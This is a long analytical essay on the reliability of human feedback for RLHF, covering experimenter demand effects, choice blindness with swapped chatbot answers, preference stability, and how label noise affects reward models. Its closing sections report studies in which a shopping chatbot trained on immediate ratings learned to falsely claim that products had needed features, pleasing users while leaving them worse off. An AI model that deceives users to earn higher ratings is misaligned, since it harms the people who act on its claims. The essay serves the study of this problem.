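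Whether a label meant to teach the AI counts as an error depends on the labeler's role. Developers need such labels from people who decide on behalf of the public, but they bias data meant to predict which answers users will like. A developer could randomly assign labelers to one of two questions, "Which answer would you rather receive?" or "Which answer should the chatbot give people?", and measure how far their choices differ. Neither wording prevents exaggeration, because labelers can overstate their views about what the chatbot should say as easily as their own tastes.

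### Good subjects

The worry that participants try to please the experimenter goes back to a 1962 paper by the psychologist Martin Orne. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) describes his argument that participants want to be "good subjects". They use the recruitment notice, the materials and the researcher's manner to work out what the study is meant to find, and then try to behave accordingly. The resulting change in behavior is called a demand effect.

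Mummolo and Peterson distinguish trying to please the experimenter from reacting to being observed and from giving whatever answer looks respectable. Any of the three could make a person reject a $2 offer. She may guess that the researchers expect AI trainers to be strict, feel watched because of the picture of the webcam, or want to look principled.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, define the problem more exactly. Let a(1) and a(0) be the natural behavior of the treated and control groups, meaning what they would do if they had no wish to please anyone, and let D(1) and D(0) be the changes due to demand. The experiment measures

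[a(1) − a(0)] + [D(1) − D(0)]

Pressure to look fair biases the estimate only to the extent that the treatment adds to it. If both groups feel the same pressure, the second bracket is zero.

In the experiments on AI training, a participant who wanted to please the researchers would have had to guess which way to change her behavior. The instructions didn't mention fairness as a goal or explain how the AI would learn, and each participant saw only one condition. She could reasonably have guessed that the researchers expected trainers to be more cooperative and accept more offers. This makes a pure demand effect less likely, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the webcam, which only the training groups saw. A better control group would see the same webcam with the words "Offer used for research".

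### Making the hypothesis harder to guess or to serve

Researchers often hide what they are testing. Mummolo and Peterson mention a study of implicit racial attitudes in which researchers told participants that it was about "people and places in the news". In a labeling study, an experimenter could say that the study is about how people watch traffic and introduce a video of a crash as a test of whether the video player works. In the driving study by Dandekar and colleagues, the expected answers were less obvious because all the clips that people compared showed legal driving. But researchers testing how people act when they know they are training an AI have to tell them so, and can hide only that other participants were told something else.

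Another precaution is to describe the environment without telling people what to choose, as the text about the slippery ground mostly did. For a warehouse robot, the instructions might say that its camera cannot detect objects closer than half a meter, instead of asking labelers to prefer clips in which it keeps its distance. The description is still a hint, because a labeler who reads about the camera just before comparing two clips can easily guess why the experimenter mentioned it.

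Experimenters can also use payments to discourage labelers from trying to please them. In a route-planning game, they could run each chosen route under the true dynamics and pay the labeler 20 cents if the robot arrives. A labeler who believes the ground is firm but chooses the detour to be helpful would then lose the 20 cents if the detour takes too long. The method needs an outcome that everyone agrees is better, so it does not work for the tone of a chatbot's answer. Payment also does not remove the wish to please. In a task where people pressed keys for pay, de Quidt and colleagues estimated that pleasing the experimenter was worth as much to participants as a 20% increase in the incentive.

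Many researchers ask participants at the end of a study what they think it was about. After a labeling session, researchers could compare the effect of the treatment among people who guessed the hypothesis and people who did not. But if the treatment influences the guess, dividing people by their guesses creates the same bias as filtering on an attention check after the treatment. Participants can also know the topic without knowing the expected result. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment that asked Americans to follow political creators online, 73% of respondents listed learning about the creators' effect on political attitudes as a purpose of the study. This is unsurprising because the researchers had told everyone that they might be asked to follow such creators.

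As a more useful check, the researchers in that experiment compared participants' claims to have voted with official records and found that 28% had falsely said they voted. The estimated effects on political positions were nearly the same for these people as for those who had answered accurately, which would be surprising if the effects came from a wish to give the right answer. In a labeling study, the experimenter could ask people whether they had read the guidelines to the end and compare their replies with a record of the pages they had opened.

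*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* offers a weaker defense. Its treatment effects varied with age, and the paper argues that experimenter demand would not produce this pattern because the conditions had nothing to do with age. But older and younger people may differ in how much they want to please a researcher or how easily they guess what the researcher wants.

### Creating a demand effect on purpose

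De Quidt and colleagues openly tell some participants that the researchers expect them to do more of something, tell the rest that they expect less, and measure how much behavior changes. If these statements influence people at least as much as any hint hidden in the original design, behavior without any hint lies between the two results.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people choose gentler answers when they are told that their choices will train a chatbot. Half the labelers read that, and the other half read that their choices are for a survey. Within each half, a further sentence says that the researchers expect people who read these instructions to choose the gentler answer more often than usual, or less often. These are invented results:

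| | Researchers expect more | Researchers expect less |
|---|---|---|
| Choices train a chatbot | 56% | 48% |
| Choices are for a survey | 44% | 36% |

The smallest effect consistent with the table is 4 percentage points (48 − 44), the difference between trainers whom the sentence pushed down and survey-takers whom it pushed up. The largest is 20 points (56 − 36), the difference between trainers pushed up and survey-takers pushed down. Training would therefore have a real effect of between 4 and 20 points, and sampling error would widen that range.

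The method assumes that, on average, people do not defy the researchers. De Quidt and colleagues found strong support for this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks. A sentence stating what the researchers expected produced an average gap of 0.13 standard deviations between people pushed toward higher responses and people pushed toward lower ones. With a stronger sentence, beginning "You will do us a favor if", the average gap was 0.6, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks.

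They also applied the method to a treatment effect, namely how much harder people worked at pressing keys when their pay depended on their score. With the weaker sentences, the effect of the incentive lay between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. With the stronger ones, it lay between 0.23 and 1.21, so even a large demand effect could not have accounted for all of it.

Mummolo and Peterson found even less evidence of demand effects in surveys. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told randomly chosen participants the purpose or the expected result. On average, this did not change the treatment effects. They also offered some participants extra money to answer as the researchers expected. This sometimes made a detectable difference, but not when they pooled the experiments. In their view, participants have only a limited ability to adjust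 their answers to a hypothesis. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the evidence and also conclude that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

A blog post on statistics, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), discusses the less comforting explanation that people who ignore the instructions will also ignore hints about the hypothesis. Inattention can't be the full explanation, since asking workers on Mechanical Turk for a favor changed their behavior by more than half a standard deviation. But it suggests that demand effects could be larger among people who read carefully, as a developer would want labelers to do.

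*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) suggests the same. The experiment varied whether participants could choose to have their decisions train an AI, and whether they could read about how the AI would use those decisions. Most people agreed to the training, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. Reading times and behavior were similar in a second experiment with a longer notice.

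The researchers conclude that disclosure changes behavior only when people engage with it. But they randomized only who had the option to read the notice, and participants chose whether to read it. Those who did may be stricter about fairness. They may also be what Orne called "good subjects", who look for clues to what the researchers want.

### Does giving up money answer the objection?

The results of de Quidt and colleagues give a rough idea of whether demand could explain the shift in the ultimatum game. Responders in that game were among the people most sensitive to demand, and the weaker sentences produced a gap of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations among them. If a hint of that strength put the group told about AI training at the top of that gap and the other group at the bottom, it would create a false effect of the same size.

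The effect of the weaker sentences could account for most of the 0.36 effect in the first experiment by Treiman and colleagues. It is too small to explain the second experiment, where the estimates were 0.62 and 0.69 and the lower ends of the intervals were above 0.3. A hint as strong as a request for a favor could produce all of these effects. The weaker sentences seem the better comparison, because the reminder appeared in every round but didn't tell people how to respond. The comparison is still loose, because de Quidt and colleagues had people respond with sliders, while Treiman and colleagues had them accept or reject each offer.

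The real stakes are only weak evidence that participants weren't trying to please the researchers, because rejecting an offer cost them so little. Participants had a financial reason to accept every offer, so anyone who rejected one to please the researchers gave up money. But rejecting a $2 offer cost 10 cents if the computer drew that round and nothing otherwise, or 0.4 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, and that larger rewards might have changed the result.

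The amount of money people gave up also doesn't show why they gave it up. Someone could reject $2 to teach the AI, express anger, look principled or help the researchers, and would lose the same amount in each case. Higher stakes would show how strong the motive is but not which motive it is.

Some people will give up money because an experimenter can see their choice. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* used a version of the game in which a rejection cost only the responder and the proposer kept his share. When the experimenter could see the decision but the proposer could not, responders rejected 58.3% of offers of 2 yuan out of 10. When neither could see it, they rejected 31.3%. The money at stake was the same, so the gap of 27 percentage points is hard to explain except by the experimenter's knowledge of the decision. But responders still rejected nearly a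 third of the offers in complete privacy, where a rejection could not teach anyone a lesson or impress anyone.

The webcam is therefore a more serious problem than the usual demand effect, because a picture of a camera in every round can make participants feel watched even if they haven't guessed the hypothesis. The experiments show convincingly that people behave differently when a conspicuous notice tells them an AI is learning from them, but not whether they are responding to the AI's learning or to the feeling of being watched.

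### When pleasing the client is the job

Unlike participants in a psychology experiment, professional raters are supposed to care what the people running the task want. The developer writes guidelines, checks whether labels follow them, and may stop hiring people whose labels do not. Workers on Mechanical Turk have a mild version of this incentive. Mummolo and Peterson note that these workers attend closely to requesters' expectations, because a requester can refuse to pay for poor work and a low approval rate shuts them out of later tasks.

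Trying to please the experimenter counts as contamination in the laboratory, but it may be a normal part of producing RLHF data. If labelers in an experiment choose more cautious answers because they guess that the researchers favor caution, the result is wrong as a measurement of what the labelers prefer. It may still correctly predict what raters will do for a company that they believe favors caution.

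Experimenters still have reason to worry about demand effects. Laboratory participants guess at the experimenter's hypothesis, for example that people who have seen a crash will become more cautious, while raters guess at what a client will approve of. Those guesses can push labels in different directions. An experiment distorted by participants' guesses about the hypothesis therefore shows that people are willing to oblige, but reveals little about the size or direction of the distortion in production.

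When a developer wants independent judgment, raters do harm by giving the answers they think it wants, because the developer may mistake its own opinions for the public's. Raters can also guess those opinions wrong. A rater who wrongly believes that the developer likes long disclaimers will favor answers that have them. The reward model then learns to score such answers higher, and no one can tell from the dataset that she was guessing what the developer wanted rather than reporting her own preference.

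*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a plausible hypothesis to test, that the circumstances in which people label can change what they notice, tolerate and reward. A label would then reflect the rater's state instead of a stable judgment of quality.

In production, professional raters all know that their labels will train an AI, so none of them are like the unaware controls in the ultimatum game. The comparison is more relevant to ordinary chatbot users, whose clicks and ratings may become training data whether or not they have read the notice saying so. A developer who combines feedback from both groups is mixing data from people who know they are training an AI with data from people who mostly don't think about it.

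Developers could use the method of de Quidt and colleagues to measure how much their own wishes influence raters. The guidelines could tell a random half of the raters that the company expects them to choose the more cautious answer more often than they normally would, and tell the other half the opposite. Developers could then compare the two groups' labels. A small gap would suggest that raters' guesses about the client matter little for that kind of question. If the gap were large, developers would have reason to state their wishes where they want compliance, and to conceal the client's identity where they want the raters' own opinions.

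## Do labels record stable preferences?

A developer who wants raters' own opinions has to assume that raters have opinions and that these would be much the same next week. The best-known challenge to this assumption is an experiment that swaps people's choices after they make them. Psychologists have used it since 2005, and in 2026 a researcher tried it on people comparing chatbot answers.

### A card trick with faces

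Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps they reported later, they detected at most 26%. The researchers called this failure "choice blindness".

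Some people gave reasons that could not have explained their original choice. One person who had chosen a blond woman said it was because she had dark hair, which was true only of the woman in the swapped photograph. Others described the face they had originally chosen, praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding. Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found the explanations equally confident, detailed and emotional with or without one.

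### Swapping chatbot answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the trick to RLHF. Fifty people from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from an Anthropic preference dataset. After ten of the 20 choices, participants saw a new page with a single answer, described as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify the choice. On four of these pages, the answer was the one they had rejected. The page did not show the other answer or indicate which side of the screen the text had been on, so participants could catch the swap only by remembering what they had read.

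Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% unreported. One participant chose an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer himself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu sorted the 200 justifications by the answer they described:

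| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 people-and-answer combinations in the third row clearly show people defending a choice they had not made. The 69 in the second row could come from participants who remembered their choice and wrote about it without rereading the screen, or who noticed the swap and ignored it.

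Language models did most of this scoring. Two of them judged whether each justification reported a swap, and they agreed every time. Their agreement shows that the rule was easy to apply, which is unsurprising because a report had to say outright that the answer on the screen was the wrong one. But the rule could still miss people who had noticed the swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), a study with pictures, also counted explanations that clearly referred to the original choice. If all 69 of Wu's second group met that standard, the share of swaps counted as reported would rise from 9% to 43.5%.

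In a questionnaire after the task, nine participants who had not reported any swaps described the manipulation. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of it.

Wu gives a 95% interval of 86% to 94% for the share of swaps that went unreported. This interval assumes the 200 trials are independent, but they come from 50 people, and someone who catches one swap is likely to watch for the next. Since 39 people reported nothing, the other 11 made all 18 reports. An interval that allows for this clustering runs from roughly 84% to 95%, regardless of how the reports were divided among the 11, so the main result holds.

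Randomization contributes little to the 91%, however, because that figure is a rate in one condition rather than a difference between two. It also doesn't show why people stayed silent.

### Not noticing, or not saying

Grassi and colleagues tested whether people notice more than they report. They had 41 people choose between color photographs and 23 choose between faces, and they swapped the chosen picture on eight of 30 trials. Participants reported 56% of the photograph swaps and 60% of the face swaps as they happened. Afterward, the researchers explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet.

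People identified 83% of the photograph swaps they had not reported, but only 29% of the unreported face swaps. Guessing can't explain this, because they wrongly picked only 3% of the other photograph pairs and 9% of the other face pairs. Of the ten people who had never reported a photograph swap, nine said the mismatches had seemed to be part of the experiment. Other participants thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had made an error. Pupils widen with surprise, and participants' pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, even when the participants said nothing.

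Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of unreported swaps. The large gap between photographs and faces makes it hard to apply that figure to text. Two chatbot answers can differ as much as two photographs, but people can't take in a paragraph at a glance. Many of Wu's pairs were also probably close, since his participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. A person who thought two answers were about equally good could defend either one without much self-deception. In both picture experiments, people were more likely to report a swap when they were more confident in their choice, but Wu did not measure confidence.

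Poor memory is another possible explanation, though it doesn't seem to be a complete one. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how sympathetic faces looked, then showed them some of their ratings altered by three points on a ten-point scale. People missed about 41% of the alterations. But when the researchers told them that some ratings had been false and asked for the originals, people gave the altered rating on only 3% of trials. A rating is easier to remember than a paragraph, so memory may matter more in Wu's task.

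The evidence that politeness explains choice blindness is mixed. Some of Grassi and colleagues' participants said they had hesitated to speak up, but *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no support for a tendency to follow social demands as the explanation. Wu's participants had no experimenter in the room to offend, though they may have trusted the website's record over their own memory.

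Researchers could improve the design by asking "Is this the answer you chose?" on every justification page, with yes, no and unsure as options. Participants could then object without interrupting the task. The question would make them more suspicious, so only a random half of participants should see it.

### The swap did not change a label

Wu argues that it doesn't matter to a developer whether labelers fail to notice that their choice was swapped or notice and don't object, because the label is corrupted either way. But the experiment didn't corrupt any labels, since participants had already clicked on the answer they preferred and the swap affected only the page that followed. In ordinary labeling, nobody reverses the choice afterward.

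The result is more relevant to bookkeeping errors. Wu mentions one in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, where correcting a scoring bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. The bug was found only through a manual inspection months after release. The swap experiment suggests that showing labelers a record of their choices would be a poor way to catch such errors.

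People who fail to notice a false record of their choice may still make the same choice tomorrow. The swap would threaten stability if it changed their later choices. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in earlier studies came to like the swapped-in option more within seconds of choosing. Wu cites similar findings for faces and political attitudes, but did not show participants the same pairs of chatbot answers again.

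### Corrupting labels on purpose

In a separate experiment without human participants, Wu measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. He took about 160,000 comparisons from the Anthropic dataset, reversed a share of the labels at random, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. He tested them on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

The reward margin is the average amount by which a model scores the preferred answer above the other. It halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and when 32.6% were reversed for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, barely changed at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

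The Bradley-Terry formula predicts much of this. With a reward gap of 3, about 95% of labelers choose the better answer. If 16.3% of their labels are then reversed at random, about 80% of the recorded labels favor that answer. This implies a gap of 1.4, which is less than half the original but still favors the better answer. If training shrank every gap in the same proportion, the reward model would rank all answers as before, so a smaller margin doesn't necessarily mean a worse chatbot.

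With 10% of labels reversed, however, the smaller model's ranking differed from the uncorrupted model's in 11% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by less than one point, nearly as many of these changes must have corrected errors as introduced them. Some may be ordinary variation between training runs, but Wu does not report how often two models trained on the same uncorrupted labels rank answers differently.

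He also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 chatbot answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the uncorrupted model. Picking helped less as corruption increased, and it did not help at all when half the labels were reversed, because the labels then contain no information. The reward model trained on those labels still gave its picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer would not have noticed the problem from its scores. It also gave longer answers higher scores.

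Reversing the labels on the closest pairs did the most harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model's preferred response changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when he reversed the 30% with the largest margins. This is surprising because in Bradley-Terry training, the gradient from a label is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the opposite label. For a reversed label, that probability is 0.95 when the reward gap is 3 and only 0.55 when it is 0.2, so reversing obvious pairs should do more damage. Wu does not say how he calculated the margins, and the result needs to be replicated before developers rely on it.

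### No bridge between the two experiments

Wu randomized the reversals in his main test, but he has not shown that real labelers' choices contain comparable reversals. He suggests that they might, if enough labels are unstable. The 91% is the share of *swaps* that people failed to report, so it can't be used to estimate how many labels are reversed. If a software bug reversed 1% of all labels and labelers missed 91% of those errors, only 0.91% of the dataset would be wrong. At that miss rate, the bug would have to reverse about 18% of labels to halve the smaller model's margin.

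The "uncorrupted" dataset already contains people's ordinary mistakes, so one also can't add them up and compare the total with 16.3%. Wu reports that researchers and labelers agreed on about 63% of the dataset's pairs, and infers from this that 10% to 15% of the labels are noise. The true figure could be higher. If each pair had one right answer and both groups made independent errors at the same rate, each group would have to be wrong about 25% of the time to agree on 63% of pairs.

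### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues address stability more directly by placing labels on a spectrum according to how much information they carry about what the person values. Non-attitudes carry the least. They are answers that people give because someone asked, even though they have no preference. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on some issues, people asked the same question at different times gave nearly random answers. Constructed preferences, which depend on whatever considerations come to mind, carry some information. Genuine preferences carry the most, and remain much the same over time and under different wordings. Measurement artifacts, such as a score from someone who misread the scale, fall outside the spectrum.

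Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling these apart by repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, and comparing a person's positions on related items. But a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all these checks, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

The researchers applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange with the same chatbot differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases don't show how common such differences are. The classification also depended largely on the researchers' view of whether anyone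 could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all the inconsistent scores for greetings and thanks as non-attitudes, but their criteria made that result very likely.

For the second check they used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. On pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded version. But not all the pairs are clearly equivalent. One prompt asks how a security researcher would find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them", while its partner asks for "detailed steps" without that reassurance, so people may have had good reason to rate them differently.

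All of this evidence is observational, because nobody randomly assigned people to one wording or the other. The ratings were also not choices between two answers. The researchers ran a survey with reworded prompts too, but it had only 15 participants and they do not present it as a controlled experiment.

### Who counts as inconsistent?

Removing labelers classed as inconsistent from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The measure of inconsistency does not involve asking anyone the same question twice, so these reversals do not necessarily mean that people who contradict themselves had been deciding the outcome.

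For each person, the researchers calculated the variance of the ratings across all the prompts on one theme, such as privacy. They divided this variance by the variance they would expect from a random selection of that person's ratings. If the ratio was high, they counted the person's ratings on that theme as inconsistent.

Suppose one labeler rates all five prompts about privacy 90, and another rates them 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100. The second labeler might give the same ratings every week, because she distinguishes between looking up a company's address and stalking a neighbor. If the two labelers' ratings on other themes are similarly spread out, her ratio will still be much higher.

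This could also explain why people with low ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Someone who considers nearly everything on a dangerous theme harmful will give uniformly high ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissive judgments, but some of the people they measure as inconsistent may be drawing finer distinctions.

The reversals also lack a comparison. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five people. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The researchers do not report how many verdicts would have changed with a random half. If 52 of 100 people consider a prompt harmful, a random 50 of them will have a majority on the other side about 27% of the time and will be evenly split another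 15%. Without a random half for comparison, the 18.6% shows that verdicts depend on who is asked, but not that unstable preferences are responsible.

In the abstract on the paper's conference listing, Ghafouri and colleagues say that the assumption of genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination". The full paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that responses often do not reflect genuine preferences. Their evidence supports the milder claim better.

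### The same question three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) measured the stability of preferences more directly. Participants recruited through Prolific compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%).

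When labelers had originally called an answer "much better", they chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". The researchers considered the weaker preferences too unreliable and tested their reward model only on the stronger ones. But with so few repeats, the 15-point difference has an interval from about −7 to 38 points. The 68% is also uncertain, with an interval from about 54% to 80% if results from the same person correlate at 0.1.

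The participants were judging answers to their own questions, which should make stable preferences more likely. But the researchers had picked pairs in which the personal information made a substantial difference, and people may well be unsure how much of it they want in an answer. A change from "slightly better" to "about the same" also seems to have counted as disagreement, so the 24 changes may include few real reversals.

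People can be more consistent when the question is closer to a matter of fact. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labelers rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When they later saw some pairs again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Agreement within one point is a looser standard than choosing the same winner, but the result suggests that carelessness does not explain all the changes in preference.

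The retest is also observational. Everyone saw the same pairs under the same conditions, so it measures how often choices change but can't identify what changed them.

### Noise or construction?

A retest rate of 68% may sound like evidence against stable preferences, but the Bradley-Terry model allows for it. Suppose a person has a fixed preference for answer A, with a reward gap of 1.39, so that she chooses it 80% of the time. The probability that she makes the same choice twice is

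0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Under this account, her preferences have not changed in three days. Her choices contain ordinary noise, and a developer who collects enough of them will recover the gap of 1.39.

Constructed preferences could produce almost the same figure. Suppose the labeler has no fixed view of the two answers. She chooses A 90% of the time if something has just made her think about accuracy, but 40% of the time if she has been thinking about warmth. When she has the same consideration in mind both times, her choices match 82% of the time for accuracy and 52% for warmth, an average of 67%.

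The difference matters because collecting more labels averages out noise but not the influence of a shared context. If every labeler works through a batch of factual questions first, they may all be thinking about accuracy, and the reward model will learn a preference for A that would disappear if they had started with personal questions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a 75% preference can be reasonable when the variation comes from people weighing legitimate considerations differently. They object to treating all variation this way, since some of it may come from the effects of wording or order, which the model should not learn.

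An experiment could separate the two accounts by randomizing the context of the retest. Labelers would first judge a few unrelated answers for either accuracy or warmth. They would then choose between the answers in each test pair, responding to the same general question in every condition. A week later, they would judge the same pairs again after doing either the same initial task or the other one, assigned at random.

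| | Choices match after the same warm-up | Choices match after a different warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference with noise | 68% | 68% |
| Preference constructed from context | 67% | 42% |
| No preference at all | 50% | 50% |

The second column distinguishes fixed from constructed preferences, but an ordinary retest provides only the first column. If the pairs were independent, about 60 repeated pairs per condition would be enough to detect a 25-point gap. More would be needed because each person contributes several pairs. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 1,400 pairs per condition. The researchers should also check that the share choosing A shifts in the direction of the warm-up, because a change in context might only make people less careful.

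The same study could test whether choice blindness affects labels. After the first session, the screen would show people one answer from each pair and say they had chosen it. For randomly selected pairs, it would show the answer they had rejected. If people later shifted toward the rejected answer more often in these pairs than in the others, the swap would have changed labels that a developer might use.

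Developers could run part of this at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, preferably in a later session, and calculate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. If developers also randomized which items came just before each repeat, they could check how much of the inconsistency depends on context.

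## Can labelers judge at once which answer will serve them?

A labeler's choices can be consistent and still wrong. Developers who train on them assume that approval given within minutes of reading an answer tracks whether the answer is correct, or whether it will help the person who acts on it. In one of the two main human studies of this assumption, people rated a shopping chatbot before and after learning whether they had bought the right thing. In the other, people tried to catch the mistakes of language models, some of which were trained with RLHF.

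### The forecast inside a rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that a rating given right after a conversation depends partly on the user's forecast of the outcome, which the chatbot has just influenced. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to a customer and an unsuitable one −1. If she leaves the conversation 90% sure that a television suits her, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it. If the true chance is 30%, the purchase is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. Exaggeration by the chatbot raises the value she expects without changing the true average, so training on immediate ratings rewards it. Exaggeration no longer improves her rating if she gives it after finding out what she has bought.

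Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the labeler a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. To test it, they trained two versions of the language model Llama-3-8B as shopping assistants. One learned from judgments made at the end of each conversation, and the other learned from judgments made after a simulated purchase. A larger language model made the judgments in place of people.

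### Two hundred shoppers

People from Prolific then tried the assistants in ten shopping scenarios. Each person needed a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, but only the assistant had the product details. In each scenario, the researchers randomly assigned ten people to each version, for a total of 100 per version. Participants could ask about the feature and the price, and received replies the researchers had generated in advance. Then they decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

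Buyers then learned whether their item had the feature, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable item scored −1, and buying a suitable item scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

In the table, the effect sizes follow from the published averages and standard deviations. Positive values favor the version trained with hindsight.

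| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight | Cohen's d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 | −0.05 (−0.3 to 0.2) |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 | 0.79 (0.5 to 1.1) |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 | 0.79 (0.5 to 1.1) |
| Buyers who returned the item | 64% | 23% | |

People were equally pleased with both chatbots at first, although one served them much worse. The averages and standard deviations for utility imply that about half of those who used the worse chatbot bought something without the feature they needed, compared with 6% to 15% of those who used the other. Among users of the worse chatbot, immediate ratings also had almost no relation to how well a person had done. The published p-values imply a correlation of about 0.07 in size, compared with about 0.34 in the other group.

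The researchers randomized the chatbot but not the timing of the rating. Everyone rated first without the outcome and then with it. Being asked twice may change an answer, especially if people take the second request as a hint that something went wrong. But repetition alone can't explain the drop in the first group's average, because both groups rated twice, and the first group's average fell by 1.09 points while the other's rose by 0.02.

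Liang and colleagues removed people who didn't explain their ratings in two reasonable sentences or who finished in under 90 seconds. They don't report how many people they removed. They applied both filters after people had used the chatbot, which carries the same risk as in the driving study. But the exclusions would have to be numerous and very lopsided to create an effect of 0.8 standard deviations.

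The small number of scenarios is a bigger limitation. Because the replies were written in advance, one false reply could mislead everybody who asked the same question, so the hundred people per group tested only ten sets of replies from each chatbot. The researchers say the hindsight version did consistently better across scenarios. If it won all ten, the probability of a result that one-sided between two equally good chatbots would be 2 in 1,024. That would still be strong evidence about these two chatbots, but another training run might produce a chatbot that exaggerates more or less.

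### What training does with the forecast

Most experiments on labelers only collect labels, but this study also trained models on each kind of feedback and scored them against a known utility, although its labelers were simulated. When the researchers trained the older Llama-2-7B with reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. The simulated outcomes didn't need to be very accurate, since utility still reached 0.12 when the small assistant's own model produced them.

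To check whether a language model could stand in for people, the researchers had 30 participants compare two stores' chatbots in each of ten scenarios. The majority agreed with the language model in all ten. With so few scenarios, that result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. Taking the majority of 30 people also removes the individual disagreement that ordinary labels contain.

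In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training on immediate feedback changed the chatbot's claims. When the product information left the required feature unspecified, the share of replies claiming that the cheapest item had it rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after. When the information showed that the item lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Asking labelers to flag misleading text might not solve this, because people in the same study who judged whether texts contained empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths and similar faults barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18).

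### What hindsight leaves out

A buyer who learns whether her purchase is suitable still doesn't know what other options she missed. In one failure that Liang and colleagues describe, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and would have been satisfied to learn that it had adjustable racks, even though she had overpaid by $180. This kind of feedback penalizes false claims about the item she buys but not the failure to mention other items.

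Outcomes can also take time to appear. The researchers prove that if a labeler sees only the first N steps of what follows, the comparison between two options can be off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

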